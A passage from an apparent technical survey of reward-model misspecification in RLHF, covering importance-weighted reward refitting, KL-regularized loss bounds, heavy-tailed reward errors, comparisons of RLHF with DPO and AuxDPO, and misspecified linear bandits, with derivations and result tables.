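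Weighting the comparisons increases variance. Ackermann and colleagues bound the excess loss of the weighted fit by a quantity proportional to the largest weight, W, so keeping the same bound takes W² times as many comparisons. For language models W can be enormous, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 106-token response 5% more likely, the response becomes about 176 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 31,000. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies similar weights to a policy's samples instead of to comparisons, and its preliminary experiments often produced weights too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

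Variance is a problem even when the ratios are known exactly. In regression experiments with numerical labels, *TILT* (2026) found that exact importance weighting quickly got worse as the shift grew. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) also found that weighted least squares did poorly under a strong shift. Unweighted least squares remained competitive when data were scarce and noisy, and stronger correction helped more as the noise fell.

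### What the weighting experiments measured

Ackermann and colleagues tested their method on summarizing Reddit posts and on a chatbot task, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge in place of humans. The baseline was standard RLHF with one fixed reward model. The table gives the share of outputs that the judge model scored above the dataset's reference responses. The new method's results are for three rounds of reward fitting. Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are families of open language models.

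| Task and policy model | Standard RLHF | Repeated refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and each other row reports a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Refitting added about 19% to the running time.

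The gains are large, but importance weighting probably explains little of them. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues cap each weight at about 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. Each comparison then counts at most 1.0023 times as much as in an ordinary fit, and one that the current policy is e^100 times less likely to produce still has a weight of 0.90. Weights this close to 1 can hardly change the best-fitting reward. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 all beat standard RLHF, with no clear trend. The tested powers do not include zero, which would refit the reward without weighting.

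After each refit, the method also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, so the policy can move further. In a single-run comparison, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time, standard RLHF with this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came without any change to the reward model. Some of the rest may come from training a fresh reward model in each round, since a new model might not repeat the errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

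A smaller experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is better evidence for the weighting itself, because it used the raw weights. They fitted a wavy reward over a two-dimensional action with a network of four hidden units, far too small to represent the whole surface. Standard training improved the policy at first and then made it worse, while refitting the network near the current policy brought the policy close to the best reward in three rounds.

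Other methods adapt the reward model without weighting old comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adjusting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, and reports faster training and a higher true reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input. Both avoid weights that multiply over tokens, but neither adds new human judgments of the responses that have become common.

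Collecting new comparisons does, and it can take fewer of them than one might expect. In the example where R has risen to 50%, the average squared weight is 638. By the usual variance formula, 10,000 old comparisons with exact weights are only about as informative as 16 new ones between responses from the current policy.

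## KL-regularized training: when the cost is quadratic in the error

Distribution shift can multiply the error in a fitted reward, but the resulting loss also depends on how developers train the policy. If the fitted reward is within ε of the truth on every response, the loss from training with a KL penalty is at most proportional to ε². This loss counts both the reward and the KL penalty.

### Two bounds on the loss

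Let η = 1/β, and let J(π) be the regularized objective under the true reward r*:

J(π) = E_π[r*(x, a)] − KL(π‖π_ref)/η.

The policy π* that maximizes J is proportional to the exponential weights given earlier, π_ref·exp(η·r*). Training on a fitted reward r̂ gives a policy π̂ of the same form, with r̂ in place of r*.

A simple argument shows that π̂ falls at most 2ε short of π*. Replacing r* with r̂ changes any policy's objective by at most ε, so it lowers the objective of π* by at most ε and raises that of π̂ by at most ε.

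A sharper bound takes three steps:

- Solve the formula for π* for r* and substitute the result into J. This gives J(π*) − J(π) = KL(π‖π*)/η for every policy π, an identity that Hong and colleagues also use.
- Write Δ = r* − r̂ for the error. Then π* is proportional to π̂·exp(ηΔ), and so KL(π̂‖π*) = log E_π̂[exp(η(Δ − E_π̂[Δ]))].
- Apply Hoeffding's lemma, which limits this logarithm to η²w²/8 when Δ stays within an interval of width w. Here w = 2ε, so the logarithm is at most η²ε²/2.

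Dividing by η gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ηε²/2.

The loss is quadratic in the reward error because J is flat at its maximum. A small error in the reward moves the policy a small distance from π*, which lowers J roughly in proportion to the square of that distance. Without the KL penalty, an arbitrarily small error can switch the policy from one response to another.

The quadratic bound is smaller than 2ε when ηε is below 4, or equivalently, ε is below 4β. The table uses ε = 0.1, and its last column gives the largest loss that any combination of rewards and reference policy can produce.

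| β | η | ηε²/2 | 2ε | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00998 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.047 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.123 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.160 |

With a strong penalty the quadratic bound is almost exact. As the penalty weakens, the worst case approaches 2ε.

Because the loss is quadratic in the reward error, learning also requires less data. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) bounds the loss by η times the variance of the reward error under a policy between π̂ and π*. Earlier analyses used a bound linear in the error, which requires on the order of 1/g² observations to bring the loss down to g. The new bound requires only on the order of η/g when g is small, so halving the loss takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. The paper also proves that no method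 can improve on this rate in general. The results cover Bradley–Terry comparisons, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, but they assume that the reward class contains the true reward.

### Learning online with a misspecified class

Hong and colleagues drop realizability, for a learner that observes numerical rewards. In each of T rounds, their algorithm does the following:

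- It fits a reward to all past observations by least squares.
- It computes a bonus for each response: a multiple of the largest disagreement between two class members that nearly agree on past data, plus ε.
- It adds the bonus to the fitted reward and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.
- It draws a response from the exponential-weights policy for this optimistic reward.

The extra ε keeps the optimistic reward at or above the true one even though the true reward is outside the class. The allowed disagreement on past data also grows, by an amount proportional to Tε², for the same reason the confidence sets for comparisons needed a larger radius.

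For a class of N functions and failure probability δ, Hong and colleagues state a regret bound of order

η·[log(NT/δ)·D + Tε²],

where D is a version of the eluder dimension. With ε = 0, only the first term remains. It grows logarithmically with T, as in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which assumes realizability. The usual rate without a KL penalty is √T. For η = 2, ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the second term is 200, compared with 1,000 for a loss of ε per round.

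The proof appears to leave out a factor of D in the second term. Hong and colleagues bound the sum of the squared disagreements by D, but their definition of D divides each squared disagreement by at least the allowed misfit on past data. Undoing this division multiplies the bound by the allowed misfit, which contains Tε². With this step corrected, the argument gives regret of order η·D·[log(NT/δ) + Tε²]. The extra factor is plausible because, in linear problems, one form of misspecification amplification grows with the number of features.

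The corrected bound is still quadratic in ε, but it improves on a loss of ε per round only when η·D·ε is below 1. If D is 20 in the example above, the misspecification term is 4,000, which is worse than the total of 1,000 from losing ε per round. If ε is reduced to 0.01, the term is 40, compared with a total of 100.

Hong and colleagues also study episodes with H steps. At every step, the class must then approximate the immediate reward plus the regularized value of the steps that follow. Their stated bound is of order η·H²·D_H + η·H³·Tε², up to logarithmic factors, where D_H sums the complexity over the steps. The factor H² arises because an error at one step also distorts the values of all earlier steps. The last term has a third factor of H because each step can have an error of up to ε. The proof uses the same count of squared disagreements, so this bound probably needs the same correction.

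These factors hardly matter if a learner treats a whole response as one action, because H is then 1. If it treats each token as a separate step, a 500-token response gives H³ = 125 million, and the bound is useless unless ε is tiny. Hong and colleagues do not know whether this dependence on H is necessary.

The algorithm requires ε as an input. If ε is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest adding Li and Yang's search over guesses for its value, which leads to some extra regret. They leave comparison feedback to future work.

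### Regret against which policy?

All of these bounds measure loss against π*, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty. That policy may be far from the one with the highest reward. In the three-response example with β = 1, π* has an average reward of 1.58, while always writing response 2 would give an average reward of 2.

The quadratic bound does imply something about plain reward. For any comparison policy π,

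E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)/η + ηε²/2.

A larger η shrinks the first term and increases the second. With the best η, their sum is ε·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)), which is linear in ε again. Suppose π always produces a response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is then 4.6, and the bound is 3.0ε, whereas choosing the response with the highest fitted reward would lose at most 2ε. The quadratic rate is therefore an advantage only if staying near the reference policy is itself a goal, or if the comparison is with policies already close to it.

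In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) judge policies by reward alone and conclude that the KL penalty is too weak when the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons from the reference policy. They propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than the KL penalty when the policy makes a rare response common.

### When likelihood picks a different reward

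The bound ηε²/2 also requires r̂ to be within ε of the true reward everywhere, which maximum likelihood does not guarantee. In the three-response example with the class (α, −α, 0), ε is 0.75, so with β = 1 the bound is 0.28. The table shows the actual loss in J.

| Reward used for training | Loss against π* |
|---|---|
| Closest member, α = −0.5 | 0.19 |
| Fit to equal counts, α = −0.43 | 0.20 |
| Fit to responses 1 and 3 only, α = 1 | 0.73 |
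| No training (reference policy) | 0.31 |

The fit to responses 1 and 3 alone loses more than twice the bound on the closest member's loss, and does worse than no training. Its largest error is 1.5, which is twice ε.

If both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, the variance result of Zhao and colleagues implies a bound for likelihood fitting. With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting reward has a mean squared error in reward differences of at most κ²ε²/4 on the compared pairs. Moving to a new policy multiplies this error by at most the density ratio C, so the loss is at most η·C·κ²·ε²/4. This bound is still quadratic in ε, but for rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 2, C can reach 7.4 and κ is 5.1, which makes the bound nearly a hundred times ηε²/2. It grows quickly as the penalty weakens, since C can grow like e^η.

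### Reward errors with heavy tails

A more basic objection is that the largest error may have no useful limit. Reward models usually end in a linear layer, so their construction does not bound their output, as Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that, with such errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high fitted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more true reward than the reference policy.

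Such a policy raises the total probability of all responses whose fitted reward exceeds a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average fitted reward, however high t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those responses rose. For heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

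For example, suppose the fitted reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces responses above this threshold 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. This raises its average fitted reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same but the KL divergence is 0.0003. If the fitted reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, Mroueh's bound √(2·KL) would limit the gains at these KL divergences to 0.55 and 0.02.

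That bound also explains why the true reward doesn't improve. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference can barely increase it, so nearly all of the increase in fitted reward is error.

The quadratic bound doesn't apply here because Hoeffding's lemma requires a bounded error, and no finite ε limits the error on every response. If the fitted reward is heavy-tailed, the derivation fails one step earlier, because the average of exp(η·r̂) under the reference policy is infinite for every positive η. The exponential weights then cannot be normalized, so π̂ does not exist. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they name heavy tails as an open problem.

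A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so in practice π̂ exists and ε is finite. But ε may be too large for either bound to be useful. Suppose all responses have a true reward of 0, and the fitted reward is also 0 except for one response, where it is 100. Even if that response has probability 10^−40 under the reference policy, training with β = 1 raises its probability to 99.96%. The trained policy's J is then 92 below the optimum, entirely because of the KL penalty. The elementary bound on this gap is 100, and the quadratic bound is 1,250.

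Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see how likely such errors are, and found mostly light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses generated by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in fitted reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model. The low-KL construction is therefore unlikely to work with the responses they found, but they searched very few of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also point out that other policies can have high objectives too, and that training might more plausibly increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

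Light tails are not enough to make training safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true reward has no upper limit and that the error and true reward are light-tailed and independent. But independence is doubtful. For example, if a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre responses, its highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall under heavy optimization.

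Clipping the fitted reward restores a finite ε, though it adds error if the true reward takes extreme values, as financial returns do. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the penalty to a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. In the example with tail probability 1/t³, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 at t = 1,000 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so the construction incurs a larger penalty as t grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence keeps the average fitted reward finite for a class of heavy tails that fall faster than any power of t. They do not prove that the true reward improves, and in their controlled experiments they added the heavy tails to the reward themselves.

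## Small reward models against direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO still searches a reward class, because every policy implies a reward, so removing the reward model does not necessarily remove the problem of a class that is too narrow.

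### The reward implied by a policy

If the policy can take any form, the optimal policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β·log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood with β·log(π/π_ref) and trains the policy to maximize that likelihood. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another. The implied reward difference is 0.1·log 4 = 0.14, which predicts that the first response wins 53% of the time. To predict a 73% win rate, training would have to multiply the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by e^10, about 22,000.

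DPO is popular because it needs less compute and tuning than RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues note that the second stage of RLHF has to generate responses repeatedly and is sensitive to its settings, whereas DPO is ordinary supervised learning.

A policy class defines a reward class, the set of all β·log(π/π_ref) for policies π in the class. If the policy class contains every possible policy, the implied rewards include every reward, up to shifts that depend only on the prompt. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, so its implied rewards are only a small part of that space. Running DPO on a low-rank adapter narrows the reward class, just as freezing most of a reward model does.

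For DPO, realizability means that the policy class contains π*, the policy that maximizes average true reward minus the KL penalty. The rewards implied by the policy class include the true reward if and only if the class contains π*.

### Bounds when the true reward is not linear

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when the reward class contains only weighted sums of d_R features and the true reward is not one of them. The policy class is log-linear, which means that a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features. They bound the plain reward that the final policy loses against the best policy. Without constants and factors that depend on the data, the bounds are

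- for two-stage RLHF, D + √(d_R/n) + 2ε
- for DPO, D + d_P/(βn) + min(2ε, β·KL(π_Π‖π*)), where π_Π is the best policy in the class.

The term D arises because training includes a KL penalty that is not part of the final score. D is at most β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy.

Neither more comparisons nor a different β reduces the 2ε in the RLHF bound, whereas every term in the DPO bound can shrink. If β falls in proportion to 1/√n, then D and d_P/(βn) both fall at that rate, and so does the last term as long as its KL divergence stays bounded.

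For example, suppose both classes use 100 features, ε is 0.1, and the best policy always writes a response that the reference policy writes 1% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons and the best β for each method, the bound is 0.30 for RLHF and 0.43 for DPO. With a million comparisons it is 0.21 for RLHF, nearly all of it approximation error, and 0.04 for DPO.

This result assumes that the policy class contains π*, which makes the last term in the DPO bound zero. The assumption is reasonable when the policy has richer features than the reward model, such as when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model but trains only a linear head for the reward. If both used the same features, a true reward outside the reward class would also put π* outside the policy class.

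The assumption also becomes harder to satisfy as β falls. In the example with a million comparisons, the best β is about 0.005, so a reward difference of 1 requires the policy to shift the log of a probability ratio by more than 200. Nika and colleagues put a fixed limit on the size of the policy's weights. Unless the reward is constant, no class with such a limit contains π* once β is small enough.

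### Which class is too small

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, allow any reward class and any policy class. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and judge a policy by the regularized objective J.

One small example covers their main cases. Three responses have true rewards (1, 1, 0), and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. The restricted class requires the third response's reward to be the average of the other two, so it cannot represent a bad response next to two equally good ones. The restricted policy class imposes the same condition on log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, the resulting values of J are:

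| Reward class | Policy class | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.67 | 0.67 |

RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy class is too small. It learns the true reward and then finds the best policy it can represent, which writes one of the two good responses almost every time. DPO instead fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Raising the first response above the third would lower the second below the third, and these two effects cancel exactly. DPO therefore gives all three responses the same implied reward and leaves the policy at the reference. The gap disappears for β above 1/3, because the KL penalty then makes the reference policy the best choice for RLHF too.

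When only the reward class is too small, DPO does better than RLHF. RLHF now fits a reward that is equal for all three responses, so its second stage has nothing to improve. DPO can represent π* and finds it.

When the reward class and the policy class are too small in the same way, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward and end with the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that an online version of DPO, which compares responses from the current policy, can then do better than either. In their example, the true rewards are (24, 12, 0) and β is 1. The restricted class puts the third response between the other two, and the first response can be at most e^4 times as likely as the second. When the three pairs are compared equally often, RLHF and ordinary DPO both reach a J of 15.6. Online DPO reaches 20.3, the best the class allows, because comparisons between the second and third responses become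 rare as the policy moves toward the first. Those comparisons had limited how far the policy moved in that direction.

When both classes are too small and one is smaller than the other, either RLHF or DPO can do better, though Shi and colleagues had to use rather artificial examples to show this. In one, the reward class contains a single wrong reward, which ranks one of the two good responses last. RLHF still outperforms DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because that reward happens to move the policy away from the bad response. In another, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse than DPO, but the difference in J is only about 4.5 millionths.

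Shi and colleagues argue that in language models, the policy class is more likely than the reward class to be too narrow. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so it must also represent how well the reference policy would continue from there. This function is harder to learn, which may explain why developers can use reward models much smaller than their policies. InstructGPT, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

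### A test on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness in place of human judgment. They then trained policies with RLHF and online DPO on 10,000 prompts, using three random seeds.

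The weak reward model had everything frozen except the linear head and the last block of layers. The strong reward model was the stand-in itself. The weak policy had the first half of its blocks frozen, and the strong policy had no frozen layers.

| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | RLHF |
| Weak | Strong | Online DPO |
| Weak | Weak | Online DPO |

The first two results match the theory. Shi and colleagues attribute the third to a reward model that was even more restricted than the policy. When both models were strong, RLHF gained an advantage as the researchers scaled up the rewards, which also fits their analysis of online DPO.

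The second and third results are weaker evidence than they look. Online DPO received the stand-in's exact preference probabilities for responses it had just generated, while RLHF used a reward model fitted beforehand to an existing dataset, so DPO had better information as well as a larger reward class. Refitting the weak reward model on the same fresh comparisons would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the class.

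Shi and colleagues also point to larger studies with the same pattern. RLHF beat DPO in experiments on Llama and Tülu 2 models with good reward models, while in the original DPO paper, DPO beat RLHF with a reward model built on GPT-2 Large. Those studies compare whole training pipelines, so the size of the reward class is only one possible explanation.

### When a simple reward saves data

A simple reward class has an advantage if the true reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, but learning a reward model takes fewer comparisons than direct preference optimization. Each response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. Reward learning can use this sparsity through an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes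 most of them to zero.

The policy's weights are not sparse. Its probability for a first token has to reflect the rewards of the second tokens likely to follow, and in this task that adds a term involving all d features. On the compared pairs, the reward model's squared error is at most of order √(k·log d/n), while the error of DPO's implied reward is at least of order d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, without constants, these are:

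| Comparisons (n) | Reward model, upper bound | DPO, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 14,500 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The bounds separate the methods only when n is below about d²/(k·log d), which is 14,500 here. The lower bound also requires n to be at least of order d, so the separation holds for roughly 1,000 to 14,500 comparisons. Above that range, RLHF can use a reward model fitted without the penalty, whose error is also of order d/n, so the bounds do not show that DPO is better.

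For the final policy, the bounds favor RLHF over a narrower range of sample sizes. The upper bound on RLHF's loss is of order (k·log d/n)^(1/4) and the lower bound for DPO is still of order d/n, so they cross at about 2,400 comparisons.

The lower bound also treats the dense term as unknown. In this task, a learner could calculate that term from the reference policy and the features, subtract it, and apply the ℓ1 penalty to what remains. Standard DPO does not do this, but a lemma in the same paper implies that DPO would match the reward model's rate if it did.

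In a second experiment with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons labelled for overall quality or for safety. With both kinds of label, the reward model outperformed DPO's implied reward as the data became scarcer. This result is consistent with the theory but does not show that sparsity caused it.

### Two opposite verdicts on DPO

Nika and colleagues show that DPO can avoid an error that RLHF cannot, assuming that the policy class contains π*. Gopalan and colleagues assume that the class does not contain π*, and show that DPO can then leave a policy worse than it started, even with unlimited data. In the three-response example, DPO fails because the policy has only one parameter, and the comparison with RLHF assumes an accurate reward.

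The DPO guarantee needs the policy class to contain π*, and having a good policy in the class is not enough. By the identity from the analysis of KL-regularized training, the term β·KL(π_Π‖π*) in the DPO bound is exactly the J that the best policy in the class loses relative to π*. With true rewards (1, 1, 0) and the restricted policy class, this term approaches β·log 2 as β falls, and so goes to zero. But DPO stays at the reference policy for every β, so it always loses a third of a unit of reward.

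As a rough guide, DPO is the safer choice when the policy is flexible and the reward model would be small. RLHF is safer when the policy is heavily restricted, for example to a small adapter, and a good reward model is available.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a version of DPO for restricted policies. It is designed to find the policy that RLHF would reach with the true reward and the same policy class.

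The analysis covers large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. RLHF then amounts to a single step in the parameters, and many rewards produce the same step. Adding an offset δ(x, a) to the reward leaves the step unchanged if the average of δ(x, a)·∇log π_ref(a | x) under the reference policy is zero. AuxDPO gives every response in the data its own offset, adds the offsets to the implied rewards during training, and requires them to satisfy this condition. The offsets can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent.

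In the three-response example, the true rewards are (1, 2, 0) and the implied rewards are (α, −α, 0). The condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have equal offsets, so the only exact fit, up to a common shift, has α = −0.5 and offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0). AuxDPO therefore converges to α = −0.5 whether people compare all pairs equally often or compare responses 1 and 3 ten times as often as the other pairs. With DPO, α changes from −0.43 in the first case to 0.40 in the second.

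With β = 1, AuxDPO's policy scores 0.19 lower in J than π*. DPO's policy scores 0.20 lower with equal counts and 0.46 lower with the unbalanced ones. The best policy in the class scores 0.15 lower, so AuxDPO does not quite reach it at this β. AuxDPO also needs informative comparisons. If people compare only responses 1 and 3, the offsets can fit the data for any α, so the data do not determine α.

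Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. They trained either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model, where accuracy is how often the better response gets a higher score.

| Model and benchmark | Same benchmark: DPO | Same benchmark: AuxDPO | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: AuxDPO |
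|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. Training on UltraFeedback also raised the accuracy of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated on MMLU-Pro, from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO and to 27.1% with DPO. On law questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%.

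Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of the model they trained, using 20 seeds per setting. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last block or a rank-4 adapter inside it, as one would expect if the offsets make up for a narrow class.

The theory does not fully explain these gains, however. It gives an offset to every possible response, and there are far more responses than parameters, so many sets of offsets satisfy the condition. The implementation has offsets only for the responses in the data, which are usually far fewer than the parameters. The gradients of these responses are then generally linearly independent, so the condition holds exactly only when every offset is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and keep the offsets away from zero. The offsets may help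 in another way, such as by reducing the influence of comparisons that the policy cannot fit. The experiments also do not include two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO reaches its intended policy.

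## Online learning with a reward that is only nearly linear

A learner that chooses what to try next could, in principle, find out where its reward class is wrong and collect more data there. Theorists have mostly studied this in linear bandits, with numerical rewards. In each of T rounds, the learner plays one of k options, called arms, and observes that arm's average reward plus random noise. Each arm has d known features, and the learner assumes that the arm's average reward is a weighted sum of them. For a language model, an arm would be a response, and its features might come from a frozen backbone. Regret compares the learner's choices with playing the best arm in every round.

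Linearity is valuable because each observation gives information about all the arms. If the reward is exactly linear in d features, standard algorithms have regret of order d√T over T rounds, however many arms there are. A learner that ignores the features and estimates each of the k arms separately has regret of order √(kT). With 20 features, 100,000 arms and a million rounds, the two regrets are about 20,000 and 316,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

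### One changed reward

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on every linear problem must have regret proportional to T on some problem where only one arm's reward deviates from the linear model.

A simplified version of their argument uses many arms. Suppose an algorithm's regret over a million rounds is at most 20,000 on every linear problem with 20 features. One such problem has a best arm with an average reward of 0.5 and 800,000 other arms with an average reward of 0.25. Each play of a worse arm adds 0.25 to the regret, so the algorithm plays worse arms at most 80,000 times on average. At least one worse arm is then played at most 0.1 times on average, so the algorithm has at least a 90% chance of never trying it.

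Raising that arm's reward to 0.75 changes nothing the algorithm observes in the runs where it never tries the arm. In those runs, it makes the same choices as before and loses at least 0.25 per round. Its regret is at least 225,000 on average. Ghosh and colleagues need only about √T arms, because their proof also covers runs in which the algorithm plays the changed arm a few times.

The loss per round in this example is no larger than the misspecification level ε. If one of the features is constant, a linear reward can come within 0.25 of every arm's reward, so ε is at most 0.25. The example shows that regret can grow in proportion to T, but not that regret per round can greatly exceed ε.

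### Testing for linearity

Ghosh and colleagues propose testing whether the reward is linear before relying on the features. Their algorithm works as follows:

- It plays d + 1 arms equally often.
- It fits the d weights to the first d arms and predicts the reward of the last one.
- It compares a confidence interval for this prediction with an interval computed from the last arm's own rewards.
- If the intervals overlap, it uses OFUL, an optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, in all remaining rounds. Otherwise it uses UCB, which ignores the features.

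The regret is of order d√T if the reward is linear, and close to UCB's √(kT) if large departures from linearity are common. "Common" means that when the test's d + 1 arms are chosen at random, the prediction for the last one is off by at least a fixed amount with probability 1 − b. In that case the regret bound also contains a term b·T, because the test may happen to use arms that look linear, so b has to be tiny.

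The test cannot be relied on to detect a single changed arm. In the example above, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of including that arm. If it leaves the arm out, it will find a perfect fit.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran the algorithm on search results from Yahoo, which they grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. The average rating was 1.13 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and 0.67 at worst. With 70 plays of each tested arm, the algorithm detected the misfit and switched to UCB, which did much better than OFUL. With 10 plays, the intervals were too wide to detect the misfit, so the algorithm kept the linear model and had high regret.

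A similar test for comparisons would need d + 2 arms, because d + 1 arms have only d independent reward differences, which d weights can usually match exactly. The fallback to UCB is a bigger problem, because UCB has to try every arm at least once, which is impossible when the arms are all the possible responses to a prompt.

### How nearly orthogonal features hide a good arm

Regret can also be much larger than ε per round. The idea comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), whose *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* studies agents that act for H steps. Such an agent may need a number of trials that is exponential in H, even if a linear function of d features approximates the long-run value of every action to within about √(H/d). This holds even if there is no noise and the agent knows exactly how its actions change the environment. Lattimore,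 Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) adapt the argument to bandits in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*.

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Lattimore and colleagues use the fact that whenever d is at least 8·log(k)/γ², there are k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most γ in absolute value. Random vectors often have this property.

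Let these vectors be the features of k arms. One hidden arm has a reward of Δ, and all the others have a reward of 0. Now choose the weights to be Δ times the hidden arm's feature vector. The resulting linear reward is exactly right for the hidden arm, and it assigns every other arm at most γΔ in absolute value. The misspecification level ε is therefore at most γΔ. In other words, for a given ε the hidden arm's lead can be

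Δ = ε/γ = ε·√(d/(8·log k)).

The learner gets a reward of 0 from every arm it tries until it finds the hidden one, so its observations don't help it choose among the untried arms. It has to try (k + 1)/2 arms on average. The table shows the hidden lead for 4,096 features and ε = 0.1.

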